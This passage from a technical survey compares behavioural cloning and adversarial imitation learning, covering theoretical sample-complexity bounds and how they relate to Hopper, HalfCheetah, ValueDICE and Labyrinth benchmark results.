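| 200 | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

With a separate policy table for each time step, the two methods' bounds cross at |S|H² demonstrations. With one table for all time steps, they cross at |S| demonstrations (20 here), which is too few for either bound to be informative. BC therefore has the smaller bound at every sample size large enough to be useful.

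AIL can also pool its data. If the transition-aware estimate counts a path as covered whenever all its states appear somewhere in D₁, the earlier derivation gives a total counting error of at most 4|S|H/(3N), which has the same order as BC's bound. AIL cannot beat that bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case, because the lower bound of |S|H/N by Rajaraman and colleagues, which allows for known dynamics, still holds here. Its instance works equally well with an expert who uses the same policy at every step.

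AIL can still do better on particular problems. On RBAS MDPs, TV-AIL's bound of 2√((|S| − 1)/N) does not grow with the horizon, whereas pooled BC's bound grows linearly with it. Ignoring constants, the two bounds now cross at |S|H² demonstrations instead of |S|H⁴. With constants, the bounds are already almost equal in the running example at 10,000 demonstrations, at 0.087 for TV-AIL and 0.089 for BC.

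### When online access cannot help

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* also proves a lower bound of order H/N for every learner, including one that knows the dynamics or can query the expert during its own episodes. The proof uses an instance with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where a single mistake reduces the reward by at most one unit.

In Standard Imitation with rare starting states, the instance behind the |S|H/N bound, N chances to query the expert help no more than N demonstrations, because practice episodes also rarely start in the states missing from the demonstrations.

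The paper concludes that no online method improves on log-loss BC for every policy class. This assumes that the learner's class contains the expert's policy, and that log |Π| does not grow with the horizon. Separate tables violate the second assumption, and online access then does help. A version of DAgger that uses the log loss has a gap of order

μ · Σ_h log|Π_h| / N,

where Π_h is the list of candidate rules for step h and μ is the recoverability limit on the cost of one mistake. In the running example with μ = 1, this is 1,386/N for either kind of expert. BC's corresponding bound is 138,600/N with separate tables but 1,386/N with one table, so DAgger's advantage disappears.

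A learner can also benefit from knowing which states to explore. The same paper adds a state to its hard instance that reveals which of the two candidate policies is the expert's. The expert never visits this state, so the demonstrations don't identify its policy, and DAgger doesn't deliberately seek the state out. A learner that does so identifies the expert's policy after a few episodes. The example is artificial, as the paper acknowledges, but it shows that the lower bound depends on there being nothing useful to explore.

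Time-dependence hurts BC only to the extent that the learner must learn each step separately. If the expert switches between k tables at known times, the missing-state argument gives 4k|S|H/(9N). If the expert is deterministic and one vector of d parameters controls the action probabilities at every step, through features that may change with time, log-loss BC's gap is of order Rd/N up to logarithms. However, a policy that shares parameters across steps can still be complex. In an experiment on a language task, where a network had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, the imitator's loss rose with the length of the sequence, as did a measure of the expert network's complexity based on its weights.

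### Random experts

Suppose an expert flips a fair coin at the first step of a 100-step episode. Heads leads to a reward of 1 at every step and tails leads to no reward, so the expert earns 50 on average. BC copies the proportion of heads in the data. With 10,000 demonstrations, this proportion is typically off by 0.005, so BC's value is typically off by 0.5. Reducing the error in value to 0.05 takes 100 times as many demonstrations, because sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations.

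*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* makes the dependence on the expert's randomness exact. Let Q_h(s,a) be the total reward the expert expects from step h onwards after taking action a in state s, and V_h(s) its average over the expert's own choice of action. Define

σ² = Σ_h E[ (V_h(s_h) − Q_h(s_h,a_h))² ],

which measures how much the expert's random choices change its expected reward. Log-loss BC then has a gap of order

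σ·√(log|Π|/N) + R·log(N)·log|Π|/N.

If σ is zero, only the second term remains, and the number of demonstrations grows as 1/ε. Otherwise the first term dominates when N is large, and solving for N gives σ²·log|Π|/ε². In the coin example, σ is 50.

Rajaraman and colleagues' log(N)/N bound for random experts in the tabular setting shrinks faster because it covers only the gap averaged over data sets, where errors on different data sets cancel. The new bound must hold for most individual data sets. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves that, under this requirement, the slower 1/√N rate is unavoidable even with three states and two actions. For every learner, online or offline, some problem has a gap at least of order σ/√N with probability at least 1/8.

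A random expert still has σ = 0 if it is optimal, because it chooses only among equally good actions and its choices do not affect its expected reward. BC then keeps the fast rate up to logarithmic factors. The slow rate appears when the expert sometimes chooses worse actions and the learner, which does not see rewards, cannot tell which ones.

The size of σ also determines how the number of demonstrations depends on the horizon. If no single action changes the expected total by more than 1, σ² is at most H, which is 100 in the running example, compared with 2,500 for the coin. For a list with log|Π| = 14 and ε = 1, the leading term falls from about 35,000 demonstrations to 1,400.

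So far, the learner has tried to match the random expert. The problem can be much harder if the randomness consists of slips that the learner should avoid. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who follows a good policy but, with probability η at each step, draws an action from a noise distribution instead. The learner must compete with the good policy. The number of demonstrations it needs when learning from recordings alone includes the factor (1 − η)^−(H+2), and no offline method can avoid this exponential growth in H in the worst case. Over 100 steps, the factor is 2.8 for η = 1%, 187 for 5% and about 46,000 for 10%.

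For example, when slips are fatal and η = 10%, only one demonstration in about 38,000 reaches the last step without a slip, so the data hardly ever show what to do late in a good episode. A learner that can query the noisy expert in its own episodes doesn't depend on these rare demonstrations. Sriraman and colleagues give an online algorithm that needs on the order of H²·log|Π|/(ε²(1 − η)²) rounds when it knows the noise, so η = 10% raises the bound by only about 23%. This result does not apply to AIL, which never queries the expert. Vanilla AIL also tries to match the noisy expert's visit frequencies, including the effects of its slips.

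### What model-based AIL estimates

Li and colleagues ask how randomness affects AIL when the learner can practise in the environment. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, repeats four steps:

- It plays an episode with the current policy.
- A no-regret method updates the reward function to increase the gap between the demonstrations and the learner's episodes.
- The learner keeps every model of the dynamics that explains its episodes almost as well as the best one.
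- It chooses the policy and model that together promise the highest reward, which encourages it to explore where the models still disagree.

The algorithm searches a class 𝓡 of reward functions instead of fitting the expert's policy, so the number of demonstrations it needs depends on log|𝓡| instead of log|Π|. This helps when rewards are simpler than policies. AIL gains nothing from learning rewards in an unrestricted table with 20 states and two actions, where a deterministic policy consists of 20 two-way choices but a reward function has 40 entries that can each take any value between 0 and 1.

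Li and colleagues compare the two methods in all four combinations of expert and dynamics. The table gives the number of demonstrations as a function of ε. It assumes that total reward is at most 1 and omits the dependence on the size of each class.

| Expert | Dynamics | Log-loss BC | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Deterministic | Random | 1/ε | σ²/ε² |
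| Random | Deterministic | σ²/ε² | σ²/ε² |
| Random | Random | σ²/ε² | σ²/ε² |

The methods differ in the second row, where random transitions affect only AIL's target. MB-AIL estimates the expert's average reward under each candidate reward function, and that average depends on which states the expert happened to reach through those transitions.

The table uses σ² for two different variances. For BC, it includes only the effect of the expert's choices, while for MB-AIL it includes all the variation in the expert's total reward, under the candidate reward function that maximises this variance. If the expert's choices hardly matter but the environment is very random, BC's variance can be close to zero while MB-AIL's is large, even in the last row. The problem in the first row is easier than it looks because Li and colleagues assume a fixed starting state. If nothing else is random, all demonstrations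 are identical, so copying one matches the expert's performance.

An identity in work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which recovers a reward function from demonstrations, shows where the extra noise comes from. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a min-max game that rewards the policy for randomness, as GAIL does. For any candidate reward, let BC's loss on a trajectory be the log loss of the policy that is best under that reward, scaled by the weight on randomness. Let AIL's loss be the best achievable value minus the reward that the trajectory collects. Then

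BC's loss = AIL's loss + Σ (value of the state reached − its expected value before the transition).

The last sum measures luck, which is zero on average but not in a finite set of demonstrations. If the expert happened to land in one state unusually often, AIL can lower its loss by rewarding visits to that state, as if the expert had tried to go there. With deterministic dynamics the sum is zero, and the two methods choose the same policy if BC considers only policies that are best for some candidate reward. With random dynamics, AIL's loss is easier to minimise, because minimising it over rewards is a convex problem and minimising BC's loss over the same rewards generally isn't.

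Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions shrinks as 1/N when rewards are linear in known features, even for random experts. This is not a 1/N rate for the imitation gap. Log-loss BC, for example, has a 1/N rate in squared Hellinger distance, but its gap shrinks only as 1/√N when σ is above zero.

### Is the slower rate built into AIL?

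Li and colleagues interpret the second row of their table as a "fundamental gap between BC and AIL". Earlier results suggest that this gap does not apply to all adversarial methods. MB-TAIL is adversarial, yet it needs only order 1/ε demonstrations in tabular problems with a deterministic expert and random dynamics. It avoids the slow rate by calculating most of the expert's distribution from recorded actions. MB-AIL, like vanilla AIL, averages each reward over the raw demonstrations and therefore keeps their sampling error.

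Their lower bound does not settle the matter either. On a certain family of problems, any imitation learner, online or offline, needs at least order σ²/ε² demonstrations. Each episode starts in a random state, and the first action decides whether the agent stays there or moves to a state without reward. The bound cannot also cover deterministic experts in random environments, because it would then contradict BC's 1/ε rate. It therefore supports the rows for random experts but gives no AIL-specific result for the second row. Even for random experts, it is smaller than MB-AIL's upper bound by a factor of log|𝓡|.

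Li and colleagues also describe a 1/ε rate by Rajaraman and colleagues as a "tabular-specific artifact". The description comes from a footnote in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and refers to BC's average gap with random experts. It doesn't apply to MB-TAIL's rate, which has a different origin, and replay estimation already extends the idea behind MB-TAIL beyond the tabular setting. How well this works with large policy classes depends on whether the learner can recognise the states where its cloned policy is right.

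### Fast rates for a regularised objective

The 1/ε rates that Zhou and colleagues prove for demonstrations and practice episodes depend on the penalties in their objective. Their learner and adversary play a game over

L(π,r) = J_r(π^E) − J_r(π) − (α/2) · Σ_h [ ω·E_expert(r_h²) + (1 − ω)·E_learner(r_h²) ].

Here J_r(π) is the policy's total reward under r minus τ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, summed over the episode. The reference might be a BC policy or uniform random choice. The last term of L penalises the adversary for choosing large rewards, and ω divides that penalty between states the expert visits and states the learner visits. If α and τ were both zero, L would be the ordinary difference in value, and the game would be standard AIL.

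The reward penalty makes small mismatches matter less. Suppose a cell has average frequency w and the learner's visit frequency there differs from its target by x. Without the penalty, the adversary can gain |x| from this cell. With it, the adversary chooses the cell's reward r to maximise r·x − (α/2)·w·r², and the maximum is x²/(2αw) when x is small. Sampling error makes x² about w/N, so each cell contributes about 1/(2αN). In the running example with 20 equally likely states, 10,000 demonstrations and α = 1, the sampling errors add up to about 0.1 over all 100 steps, compared with 4.5 under the generic AIL bound.

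The new objective squares the errors. A squared error of order 1/N corresponds to an unsquared error of order 1/√N, so the errors themselves have not become smaller.

To compare the result with the ordinary imitation gap, we can add back what the penalties removed. If the regularised game's gap is at most ε and the reference policy is uniform, then

ordinary gap ≤ ε + αH/2 + τH·log|A|.

With α = τ = 0.1 in the running example, the last two terms are 5 and 6.9, and they stay in this guarantee however many demonstrations there are. The policy penalty also makes the learner act a little more randomly than the expert, because a deterministic expert is far from a uniform reference and moving towards the reference reduces the penalty.

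Smaller penalties reduce this bias but slow learning. Zhou and colleagues' bound on the number of demonstrations is of order H/(αωε) times the logarithm of the reward class's size, as long as α is not large. Setting αH/2 = ε gives α = 2ε/H, which turns H/(αωε) into H²/(2ωε²). Reducing τ in the same way makes the bound on practice episodes of order 1/ε² as well. For the ordinary gap, this calculation gives the usual AIL rate.

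### Large state spaces

When there are too many states for a table, the logarithm of a function class's size replaces |S|. *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents OPT-AIL, which needs on the order of H²·log𝒩(𝓡)/ε² demonstrations, where 𝒩(𝓡) is the size of the reward class at a single step after rounding. It also needs on the order of H⁴/ε² practice episodes, multiplied by a measure of how hard the environment is to explore and by the logarithms of the sizes of the reward and value classes. The theorem requires that the value class contain the optimal values for every candidate reward, and that computing values one step further back from any function in the class give another function in the class.

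Xu and colleagues compare this with H³·log|Π_h|/ε² for BC, which makes AIL better by a factor of H if the classes are equally large. The BC figure is for the worst case, in which the expert is random and uses a separate rule for each step. If the expert is deterministic and uses the same rule at every step, BC needs only order H·log|Π|/ε, which makes it better than AIL.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

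All the BC guarantees above require a policy class that contains the expert's policy. The class may not contain it if, for example, a robot has too few joints to copy all of its human teacher's movements, or a car lacks information that a human driver has. If the best policy in the class still errs at an average rate of ε_apx in the expert's states, BC's bound includes the term H²·ε_apx, which more demonstrations do not reduce. In the running example, an error rate of 1% is enough to make the bound useless.

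In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study when practice in the environment can avoid this quadratic term. In general it cannot do so efficiently. They cite a lower bound with about 2^H states in which a learner needs up to 2^H practice samples or queries, even if each query returns the expert's exact expected reward for an action. The number of demonstrations is not the obstacle, because they describe a tournament algorithm for which that number depends only on the logarithm of the number of policies. However, the algorithm must compare every pair of policies.

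Their positive result requires a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. For any policy and reward function in the learner's classes, we can compare two improvements to the policy, both averaged over the expert's states: the improvement from the best possible choice of action, and the largest improvement that a single policy in the learner's class can achieve. The completeness error ε_Π is the largest gap between the two over all such policies and rewards. A robot that cannot use its teacher's grip may still have a small ε_Π if another grip works almost as well, but BC would count every use of that other grip as an error.

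Their algorithm trains an adversarial learner from restarts in the expert's states. With unlimited demonstrations and n rounds, its gap is at most

H·ε_Π + H²·ε_opt + H·√(log|𝓡|/n),

where ε_opt is the error in each round's policy search. More computation reduces the last two terms. The first is linear in H, whereas BC's corresponding term is quadratic, but ε_Π can itself be as large as H. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues treat ε_Π as a constant. Since the total reward is at most H, the bound is informative only if that constant is below 1. In the running example, a gap of 1 requires ε_Π of at most 0.01.

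An expert's policy can be hard to represent even when its consequences are simple. A driver may choose between two equally good lanes for reasons that have nothing to do with the traffic. A learner that copies the driver has to learn how the driver chooses, while one that knows the value of each lane can take either. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* studies learners with a list 𝒬 of candidate value functions that contains the expert's. Its algorithm, OVI, learns one step at a time. It visits states with the policy it has learned so far, asks the expert for an action in each and looks for a value function under which the expert's actions are much better than its own. It then shifts probability towards the actions that this function favours. The number of queries grows with log|𝒬| and, in general, as 1/ε⁴, but does not depend on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's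 policy. A variant reduces the queries to order 1/ε² but still needs order 1/ε⁴ practice episodes.

The paper constructs a family of problems with two-step episodes, about X states, deterministic transitions and only two candidate value functions. Every offline learner needs at least order X/ε demonstrations on some problem in the family. So even when the learner knows that the expert's value function is one of two candidates, BC and every other offline method can still need a number of demonstrations that grows with the number of states. On the same problems, OVI needs only one query in a state that the expert never visits.

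The offline lower bound does not apply to AIL, because AIL can practise in the environment, and OVI's guarantee does not apply because AIL cannot ask the expert what to do there. The same paper also proves a lower bound for learners given a list of candidate rewards. Even when the list contains only the true reward, these learners need at least order X/ε episodes of interaction. MB-AIL needs no demonstrations in that case, but on these problems it would instead need an amount of interaction that grows with the number of states.

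## What robot-control and game benchmarks add

The tabular theory of AIL grew out of experiments in which neural networks controlled simulated robots. A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state, and bounds that contain |S| do not apply directly. The experiments can still help show whether AIL outperforms behavioural cloning there for the reason the theory gives (it avoids mistakes that end all further reward) or for another.

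### The 2016 comparison

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on three small classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and six in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each task they trained an expert on the true rewards, recorded demonstration sets of different sizes, and trained GAIL, BC, FEM and GTAL with the same policy network. BC trained on 70% of the recorded state-action pairs and used the rest to decide when to stop.

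Most of the walking and running tasks were tested with 4, 11, 18 or 25 demonstrations, and Humanoid, the hardest, with 80, 160 or 240. Only the classic tasks included a test with one demonstration. Xu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that AIL succeeds with a single 1,000-step demonstration, but that evidence comes from later work.

The demonstrations were also incomplete, with about 50 state-action pairs each. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) repeated this set-up by keeping every 20th step of each trajectory. They say they did this to make the task harder, and that BC is competitive with GAIL when given full trajectories.

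The table gives average total rewards for some of the tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations | BC | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
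| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

With four subsampled demonstrations on Hopper, a one-legged robot, BC scored barely better than random actions, which score 14. GAIL matched the expert, but it used 25 million steps of interaction with the environment.

Reacher is the exception, where BC did better. A robot arm must touch a target that the environment places at random at the start of each episode and then leaves in place. As with the delivery robot discussed earlier, no action can turn one destination into another, so the theory would suggest this result. But a Reacher episode lasts only 50 steps, so demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs would have been complete, and BC may have done better simply because its data had not been thinned.

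The walking and running results are also noisier than they look. Each score is an average over 50 episodes, but apparently from a single trained policy. On Walker, a two-legged robot, BC scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations and 1,264 with 18. States missing from the demonstrations cannot explain this drop, so part of the difference between the methods probably reflects luck in training.

### One demonstration on Hopper

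Xu and colleagues used Hopper to connect their theorem on RBAS MDPs to practice. The episode ends when the robot falls, which has the same effect as entering a bad absorbing state. They compared behavioural cloning with a neural version of TV-AIL, averaging the results over five runs.

| Steps H | Demonstrations N | Expert's total reward | BC's gap | TV-AIL's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 222 | 2.6 | 15.9 |
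| 500 | 1 | 1,534 | 571 | −5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3,202 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 6,497 | 6,241 | −32 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3,202 | 2,885 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3,202 | 1,397 | 7.4 |

A negative gap means that the learner earned more than the expert. As on RBAS MDPs, TV-AIL's gap shows no clear growth with the horizon, while the share of reward that BC loses rises from 1% at 100 steps to 96% at 2,000. At 100 steps BC did at least as well as TV-AIL, though the runs varied too much to say with confidence which was better.

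The benchmark results only partly match the theory. On the tabular test problem, BC lost 98.9 out of 100 at the shortest horizon, because one demonstration left almost every cell of the table empty. On Hopper, it lost almost nothing over 100 steps. BC does much better there because a network can apply what it learned in one posture to similar ones, and because the network uses the same policy at every step.

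BC's own reward is harder to explain. Subtracting the gap from the expert's reward gives about 962 at a horizon of 500 steps, 659 at 1,000 and 256 at 2,000. Compounding errors would explain why the gap grows with the horizon, because the expert keeps collecting reward after BC has fallen. They do not explain why BC would fall sooner when the episode could have lasted longer, especially since a longer complete demonstration contains more data. Something else in the data or the training must have changed with the horizon. Xu and colleagues do not state whether they thinned these demonstrations.

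HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, poses a different problem for the theory. Its episodes run for the full 1,000 steps even if it tips over, so it has no built-in bad absorbing state. GAIL still beat BC there by about 5,000 with four demonstrations. A cheetah on its back may struggle to recover, but the task does not obviously belong to the class of RBAS MDPs.

### Rewards for staying alive

Part of AIL's success may come from the way programmers write its reward. GAIL's classifier, or discriminator, estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the expert. A common implementation sets the reward to −log(1 − D), which is never negative. When the robot falls, the episode ends and the rewards stop, so the learner has an incentive to stay upright whatever the demonstrations contain.

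Kostrikov and colleagues isolated this effect by fixing D at 0.5 everywhere, so that the learner received about 0.69 for every step it survived. Without using demonstrations or training the discriminator, the learner earned about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's reward and more than BC earned in their comparison.

The same bias hurts on tasks where the learner should finish quickly. In their example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. Consider a learner that goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The move from state 1 to state 2 makes up half of the steps in both trajectories, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The move to the goal is half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, which gives D = 2/3. The return move never occurs in the demonstrations, so it has D = 0 and earns nothing.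 With natural logarithms and no discounting, the two routes earn

- direct: 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79;
- with the detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.10 = 2.48.

Adversarial imitation can fail when the reward lets the learner gain by wasting time. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible, an adversarial learner with this kind of reward failed completely, even with 600 full human demonstrations.

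Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by treating the end of the episode as a separate state and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. With this change, their algorithm, DAC, learned the arm task. This brings practice closer to the tabular theory, where the bad state is part of the table and visits to it count as a mismatch. Xu and colleagues built their neural TV-AIL on DAC, so if they kept this correction, a built-in reward for survival does not explain their Hopper results. Such a reward could explain some of what GAIL earned on Hopper in 2016, but not the last two thirds. It could not explain any of GAIL's advantage on HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length.

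### What thinning does to each method

Thinning the demonstrations hurts BC because it leaves states out of the data, and BC cannot handle states it has not seen. The tabular problem with 19 equally likely good states and 1,000 steps shows how large the effect can be. With one complete demonstration, BC performs almost as well as the expert in this problem, provided the expert uses the same table of actions at every step and BC pools its data across steps.

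If we keep only every 20th step, 50 pairs remain, and there is a 77% chance that at least one of the 19 states is missing. A learner that guesses between two actions in a missing state usually makes a fatal mistake within a few dozen steps, and BC's expected gap rises from almost zero to about 750 out of 1,000.

TV-AIL with known dynamics would lose far less on the same data. By the backward-induction argument, the counts at any recorded step correct the learner's actions at all earlier steps, recorded or not. At most 20 steps remain uncorrected, from the last recorded step onwards.

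The thinned benchmarks therefore do test whether a method can work out what to do in states missing from the data. But the experimenters removed those states themselves. An engineer who records a robot 50 times a second normally has every step, so the comparison of methods on complete trajectories matters more to that engineer.

### Simulators that leave little to chance

BC has a further advantage on these tasks when it is given complete trajectories, because MuJoCo's dynamics are almost deterministic and episodes start from nearly the same position. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that if transitions are deterministic and BC has seen the starting state, it repeats the expert's whole trajectory. BC can do worse than the expert only from starting states it hasn't seen, so its bound falls from order |S|H²/N to order |S|H/N, even when the policy uses a separate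 table for each step.

Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, show that copying recorded actions can be enough to score well in MountainCar and Hopper. In MountainCar, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, they recorded one episode with a reward of −106.45 and replayed its actions in 100 new episodes without looking at the state. The average reward was −104.87, better than the −110 usually required to count the task as solved. In Hopper, they found the recorded state closest to the current one and copied the expert's action. This earned 3,530, compared with 3,536 for the expert.

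Neither procedure learns in the usual sense, so a high score on these tasks is weak evidence that a method can cope with new states.

Determinism also reduces AIL's main weakness, sampling error in visit counts, because the counts vary little if every episode starts and unfolds in nearly the same way. These simulators therefore differ from Reset Cliff and Standard Imitation, which both rely on random draws.

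### The ValueDICE dispute

*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) introduced ValueDICE, an adversarial method that can train without interaction. ValueDICE seemed to beat BC in practice despite the offline lower bound. In the paper's MuJoCo experiments, it performed well with one demonstration, whereas BC usually failed to recover the expert's policy. With ten demonstrations, BC also recovered the policy.

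ValueDICE's advantage over BC is consistent with the bound, which covers only the worst case, but in *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li and colleagues give a simpler explanation. BC performed well early in training and then got worse, a sign that it was overfitting its single trajectory. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, BC nearly matched the expert, as ValueDICE did. ValueDICE already included a regulariser and performed poorly without it. The original BC baseline also had to learn how much to randomise its actions, which lowered its score when the part of the network that learned this shared layers with the rest of the policy.

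They also explain why the two methods should agree offline. Without a model or interaction, an adversarial learner can evaluate its objective only in recorded states, so it has no guidance elsewhere. For a tabular problem with one demonstration, they prove that BC's policy is the unique optimum of offline matching when the mismatch is measured by the sum of absolute differences.

Their last experiment supports AIL in a different setting. They gave ValueDICE and DAC ten thinned demonstrations and let both interact with the environment. DAC still worked but ValueDICE failed, which they attribute to its unstable method of estimating long-run rewards. Interaction therefore helped where the data had gaps, but only with an algorithm that could use it.

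Regularisation has a similar influence within AIL. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) found that dropout and weight decay, both borrowed from supervised learning, often perform as well as regularisers designed for adversarial training. Tuning one method more carefully than the other can easily reverse their ranking in a comparison.

This makes the Hopper figures more puzzling. Xu and colleagues took their BC implementation from *Rethinking ValueDice*, yet BC lost 79% of the reward with one 1,000-step demonstration. Thinned data or a lack of weight decay could explain the difference.

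### Longer episodes without larger losses

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* reports experiments that contradict the Hopper pattern. Foster, Block and Misra trained log-loss BC on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, and BeamRider, an Atari game. They varied the number of demonstrations and the horizon (episode length), and rescaled the rewards so that the maximum total did not depend on the horizon. BC's loss in reward did not grow with the horizon on Walker2d and shrank slightly on BeamRider.

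On that scale, BC's loss on Hopper would have grown from 0.01 to 0.96. Long episodes alone cannot make BC fail on robot tasks. The result fits the theory for policies that share parameters across steps and suggests that the quadratic growth on Reset Cliff, where each step has its own table, is a poor guide to networks trained on complete recordings.

Without the rescaling, a constant loss of this kind grows in proportion to H, so the result is weaker than TV-AIL's horizon-free bound on RBAS MDPs. The Walker2d and BeamRider runs tested BC against its own theory and included no comparison that would show whether AIL does better.

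### Benchmarks from 2025

Gavenski and Rodrigues built a benchmark called Labyrinth to test imitation in conditions that differ from the training data. The learner sees an image of a small maze and moves one tile at a time. The main experiment uses 100 mazes for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. All have the same start and goal but different walls. The learner gets demonstrations of shortest paths through the training mazes and may practise only in those mazes.

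| Method | Training mazes solved | Validation mazes solved | Test mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 37% | 6% | 2% |
| GAIL | 61% | 9% | 3% |
| BC, ten times as many training passes | 100% | 41% | 34% |
| BC, deeper network | 100% | 56% | 53% |

GAIL did better than BC on the training mazes, but tabular BC would have solved all of them. The moves are deterministic and the demonstrations cover the whole route, so a table that copied the recorded actions would never reach an unrecorded state. BC's 37% therefore measures how well the network learned its training data, not how many demonstrations it needed.

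On the test mazes, the two methods differ by one percentage point. Changing BC's network and training raised its score by 51 points. Gavenski and Rodrigues made such changes only for BC, so the last two rows don't show that a well-tuned BC would beat a well-tuned GAIL. They also class GAIL as a method that does not interact with the environment during training, although Ho and Ermon's version depends on interaction. It is therefore unclear whether GAIL had the interaction that is supposed to give it an advantage.

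"Generalise" also has a different meaning in Labyrinth than in the tabular theory. In a tabular representation, a new maze is a set of new labels, and demonstrations from other mazes contain no information about it. AIL could benefit only by practising in the new maze, which the benchmark forbids. Any success on the test mazes must come from the network recognising similar arrangements of walls.

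Li and colleagues report that a practical version of MB-AIL matches or surpasses the sample efficiency of existing methods. This is evidence for learning a dynamics model within AIL. It is a weaker test of their theorem, which assumes that the learner can search every model consistent with its episodes, because neural networks can only approximate that search. The choice between AIL and BC depends on whether such a method needs fewer demonstrations, not fewer practice episodes.

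### What a benchmark can test

A neural network's result on a robot task cannot refute the tabular bounds, because the lower bounds describe the worst case and the upper bounds assume a finite table and an exact optimiser.

Benchmarks can, however, test the mechanisms behind the bounds if they change one condition at a time. If missing states cause BC's failures, its score should fall as the experimenter removes more steps from the same trajectories, while AIL's should fall much less. If AIL wins because mistakes are irreversible, its advantage should shrink when the robot can get up after a fall. If the expert is deterministic, adding random disturbances to the dynamics should increase errors in the visit counts and hurt methods that match raw counts. *Rethinking ValueDice* recommends random transitions and more varied starting states for future benchmarks, which would expose weaknesses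 in both methods.

It is harder to measure whether a gap shrinks as 1/N or as 1/√N. On Hopper, TV-AIL's gap with one demonstration was 33, with a standard deviation of 36 across five runs. The gap was already close to zero, so adding demonstrations could not show which rate it follows. An experiment to distinguish the rates needs a task hard enough that both methods still have a measurable gap with the largest set of demonstrations.
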